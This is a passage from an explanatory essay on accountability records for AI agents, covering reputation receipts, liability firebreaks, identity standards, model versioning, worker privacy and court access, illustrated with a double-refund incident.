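Someone hiring an agent may also want to know how well it has worked before. Companies can already keep signed, tamper-evident logs, which provide some of the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when an agent finishes a task, its client also signs a receipt certifying that the agent did the job to a given specification on a given date. These receipts build up into a reputation. If the agent used a sub-agent, it also gives the client a signed report on the sub-agent's work, so the client can check how the agent supervised it without seeing every step.

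Agents with good reputations could then work with little oversight, while new or unreliable ones would have spending caps and closer supervision. This would give operators a financial reason to care about an agent's record.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people would game the system. An operator could improve an agent's score by accepting only easy tasks, or create many fake agents to manipulate the ratings. A competitor could report failures that never happened. An agent's reputation could also suffer because it correctly followed a client's bad instructions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for different kinds of work, and using audits to distinguish bad work from bad instructions.

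The United States has kept a comparable record on doctors since 1990. The National Practitioner Data Bank records malpractice payments and serious disciplinary actions. Hospitals must check it when they appoint a doctor and every two years afterwards, but the public can't see entries about named doctors. A doctor can dispute an entry or attach a statement to it.

The data bank also shows how a permanent record can change what people report. Hospitals must report a restriction on a doctor's right to practise there if it lasts more than 30 days, which gives them a reason to choose a shorter one. The consumer group Public Citizen found in 2009 that almost half of US hospitals had never reported a doctor. Some may have had nothing to report, but the figure is a reason not to treat a clean record as proof of good work.

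### Deciding in advance who pays

Records of identity, authority and history provide evidence if a dispute arises later. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", which settle part of any dispute in advance. At a set point in a long delegation chain, the agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human user for new authority. Since an AI agent can't pay, its operator would have to accept the liability.

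Suppose a travel agency's agent books a tour through a hotel's agent, which uses a third company's payment agent. The payment agent sends €10,000 to the wrong account. Without a firebreak, meaning a company that has accepted liability for the whole chain, the customer may have to work out which company was at fault. If the agency were the firebreak, it would pay her the €10,000 and then try to recover the money from the other companies. If the payment company had gone bankrupt, the agency would bear the loss.

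The customer no longer needs to trace the mistake to get her money back, although the agency still needs to trace it. Similarly, the main contractor on a building project often answers to the client for the subcontractors' work. Tomašev and colleagues present firebreaks as a possible design and have not tested them. They would apply firebreaks most strictly to actions that are hard to reverse, such as financial trades.

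A firebreak protects the customer only if the operator can pay. Tomašev and colleagues separately suggest that whoever takes on a task should deposit money with a neutral party before starting. This would help, but it favours operators with cash to spare.

Stopping for fresh authority has the weaknesses of any sign-off, including approval by habit when requests are frequent.

### What companies and governments have adopted

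Identity is the furthest along of the four. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) assessed ten standards, laws and guidelines and rated only one option ready for use. That option checks a running program and then issues it a short-lived workload identity, but this identity doesn't show who authorised the program's actions. OAuth 2.0, which many services use to let one application access another, works for a single handover but can't verify a longer chain of handovers.

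Adoption is also limited inside companies. According to a figure Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities.

Records shared between companies need a common standard. One candidate is AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. AIMS would combine existing standards and manage an agent's identity from creation to closure. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security sections were unfinished. It was also an individual submission, which anyone can make, so its publication did not mean the IETF had endorsed it.

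The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at a similarly early stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper on basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project.

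In October, NIST followed with a blog post on design principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The centre has also released a summary of the responses. According to its project page, the centre is still inviting comments, and even a draft project description is a later step.

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and has four parts: limiting agents' powers in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It therefore assigns accountability to people and organisations rather than to the agent itself. Otsuka and colleagues list it alongside a Singaporean security supplement that covers identity spoofing, in which an attacker poses as someone else's agent.

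The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded in a November 2025 update that it was too early to tell whether such systems would be effective or practical at scale. The work from 2026 describes the designs in more detail but provides little evidence from large deployments, so that conclusion still seems right.

### Lasting names for changing agents

If an agent keeps the same name after its model changes, its permanent record can hide the change. Suppose an agent completes 980 of 1,000 tasks, then the vendor updates its model and it completes 14 of the next 20. Its overall success rate is still 97%, but the current version has completed only 70% of its tasks.

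Chan and colleagues' rule that a new model gets a new system ID would separate the two results, but it would miss changes a company makes by rewriting the prompt or adding a tool. Descriptions also go out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, the public document that describes the model's behaviour and risks. A useful record would therefore list every version separately, and its readers would treat the success of earlier versions as weak evidence about a new one.

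Operators can also discard a name with a bad record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in online communities in 2001. If new names are free, a community can't tell honest newcomers from returning cheats, so it has to distrust all newcomers. One of their solutions was for a trusted issuer to give each person only one name.

A limit of one name would make no sense for agents, because a company may have good reasons to run thousands of instances. Attaching the record to the owner makes more sense. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving each agent a persistent identifier and a designated human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. An owner could still escape the record by forming a new company, but registering one and passing a bank's checks takes more effort than starting another agent. When the named person changes jobs, the role has to pass to a successor,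 as an incident commander's does.

### Records of agents are also records of workers

A full record of the double refunds would include when the engineer's shift began, how long the approval screen was open and how often the engineer had refused other releases. A manager could use the same data to rank engineers by speed. That would encourage hasty approvals and make the sign-offs less useful.

EU data protection law limits how employers keep and use records about their workers. An employer needs a specific purpose for collecting personal data and can't keep it longer than that purpose requires. Employees can ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected. In 2023, France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business, partly for keeping detailed productivity data on every worker for 31 days. A company that kept a record of every approval forever would need a strong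 justification.

Correcting a tamper-evident log is awkward, because changing an old entry breaks the chain that links the entries. The company can instead add a later entry that explains the mistake. It can also use codes in the log and keep the names in a separate file, so that it can delete a name without changing the log. The log may still count as personal data if someone could work out who the person was.

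In their later paper, Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people could discourage whistleblowing. If an employee used an agent to collect evidence that her company had hidden a safety problem, the agent's record would identify her to the people she planned to report.

One reply is tiered access, where different readers see different parts of a record. A payment service might learn only that a real person is responsible for an agent, while the police could get that person's name with legal authority. This is clearly better than open records, but someone still holds the full record. Hackers could steal it, governments could demand it, and anyone who receives a name can pass it on.

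### What a court can open

People may write less honestly if they expect a court to read it. The company can avoid much of this problem by keeping records of actions separate from people's explanations. Courts should be able to see that the engineer approved the release at 14:40, but the engineer's private account of why it seemed safe may deserve the kind of protection given to confidential safety reports.

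Sealed storage could protect permanent accountability records from disclosure if the law supports it. Under US law, for example, accident investigators can't release cockpit voice recorder audio to the public. In a lawsuit, a judge reviews the audio privately and can order disclosure only if the parties would not get a fair trial without it.

Courts can override a private promise of confidentiality. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them confidential until the speakers died. In 2011, police in Northern Ireland sought some of the interviews for a murder investigation, and US courts ordered the college to hand them over. A company that promises its engineers a sealed record should therefore ask a lawyer whether a court could force the company to disclose it.

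Deleting everything on a fixed date protects people too, but a court can override the schedule. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, because newspapers were suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI had to keep new conversations until September. In the US, companies also generally have to stop routine deletion once they expect a lawsuit, so users can't fully rely on a promised deletion date.

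### Who can afford the records

The cost would be hardest on small firms. Tomašev and colleagues worry that if strong verification is expensive, safety could become "a luxury good", and users with less money would rely on unchecked agents and suffer more of the failures. The researchers propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone, with more expensive checks for riskier work.

An ID requirement could also shut out people who run their own agents and have no company to issue IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to get security certificates. For now, they recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services.

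Many companies don't need shared infrastructure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A company that runs all its own agents can give them IDs and keep their logs without waiting for NIST or the IETF. The costs of doing so are mostly storage, software and staff time. Public registries and portable reputations matter more when the company's agents deal with outside parties it doesn't know.

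### Which parts should be permanent?

The main replies to these objections protect different things.

| Reply | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Privacy in everyday use | Leaks, misuse by insiders and demands from governments |
| Fixed retention | Long-term monitoring and storage costs | Harm that someone discovers after the deadline |
| Sealed storage | Honest explanations | Courts may break the seal unless a law protects it |
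| Owner-level records | Discarded names and closed instances | Which instance or person made the mistake |

An owner-level record is the best candidate to keep permanently. It need only list who ran the agent, which versions they used and when, who answers for it now, and who insures it. It contains little about individual workers, and a customer can use it to find someone who can pay.

It is better to keep detailed logs for a fixed but extendable period, of the kind Ezell and colleagues suggest, and to use tiered access. A company could then still answer for harm discovered very late, but it might never find the cause. That seems acceptable for routine work, though probably not for medical or safety-critical systems.

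A useful test from Surapani and colleagues is whether a person can contest an agent's action afterwards. A permanent record fails that test if nobody can challenge its entries, and a wrong entry could then follow an engineer from one employer to the next.

### The double refunds with permanent records

Each kind of record would have answered a different question in the double-refund case.

| What would have lasted | Question it could answer | Question it would leave open |
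|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which instance wrote each retry, and on which model version? | Should the vendor or the company have prevented the fault? |
| Authority | Who gave the sub-agents permission to change payment code? | Did anyone realise that there would be two retries? |
| History | Did the orchestrator tell either sub-agent about the other's work? | Why did the engineer think the release was safe? |
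| Liability | Which company pays first? | Who was at fault? |

Instance IDs would have helped only if they had outlasted the instances and the company had linked them to the release. Chan and colleagues do not specify how long IDs should last, but note that the answer may depend on storage and the type of work.

Delegation tokens would not have stopped the refunds. Even if the sub-agents' permissions had expired the day they finished, their code would have kept refunding customers twice for weeks. Limits on an agent don't automatically apply to the software it writes, so the payment system would still have needed its own cap on refunds.

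Authority records might have been more valuable for the contractor. If the company had recorded her assignment as carefully as the agents', an investigator could have seen which company directed her review.

A reputation system would have been misleading at first, because everyone thought the job had succeeded and both sub-agents would have received good receipts in week one. Tomašev and colleagues propose correcting an agent's reputation when someone discovers an error later. Here, the correction would have come in week six and applied to a model version that the vendor had replaced in week two.

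A firebreak would have changed little, because the company ran the agents itself and would have accepted liability for its own loss. If the vendor had run them as a service and accepted liability for their work, the company could have claimed its loss from the vendor without proving which sub-agent was at fault. If the orchestrator had stopped to ask for fresh authority, the manager might have lacked the same information that the engineer lacked.
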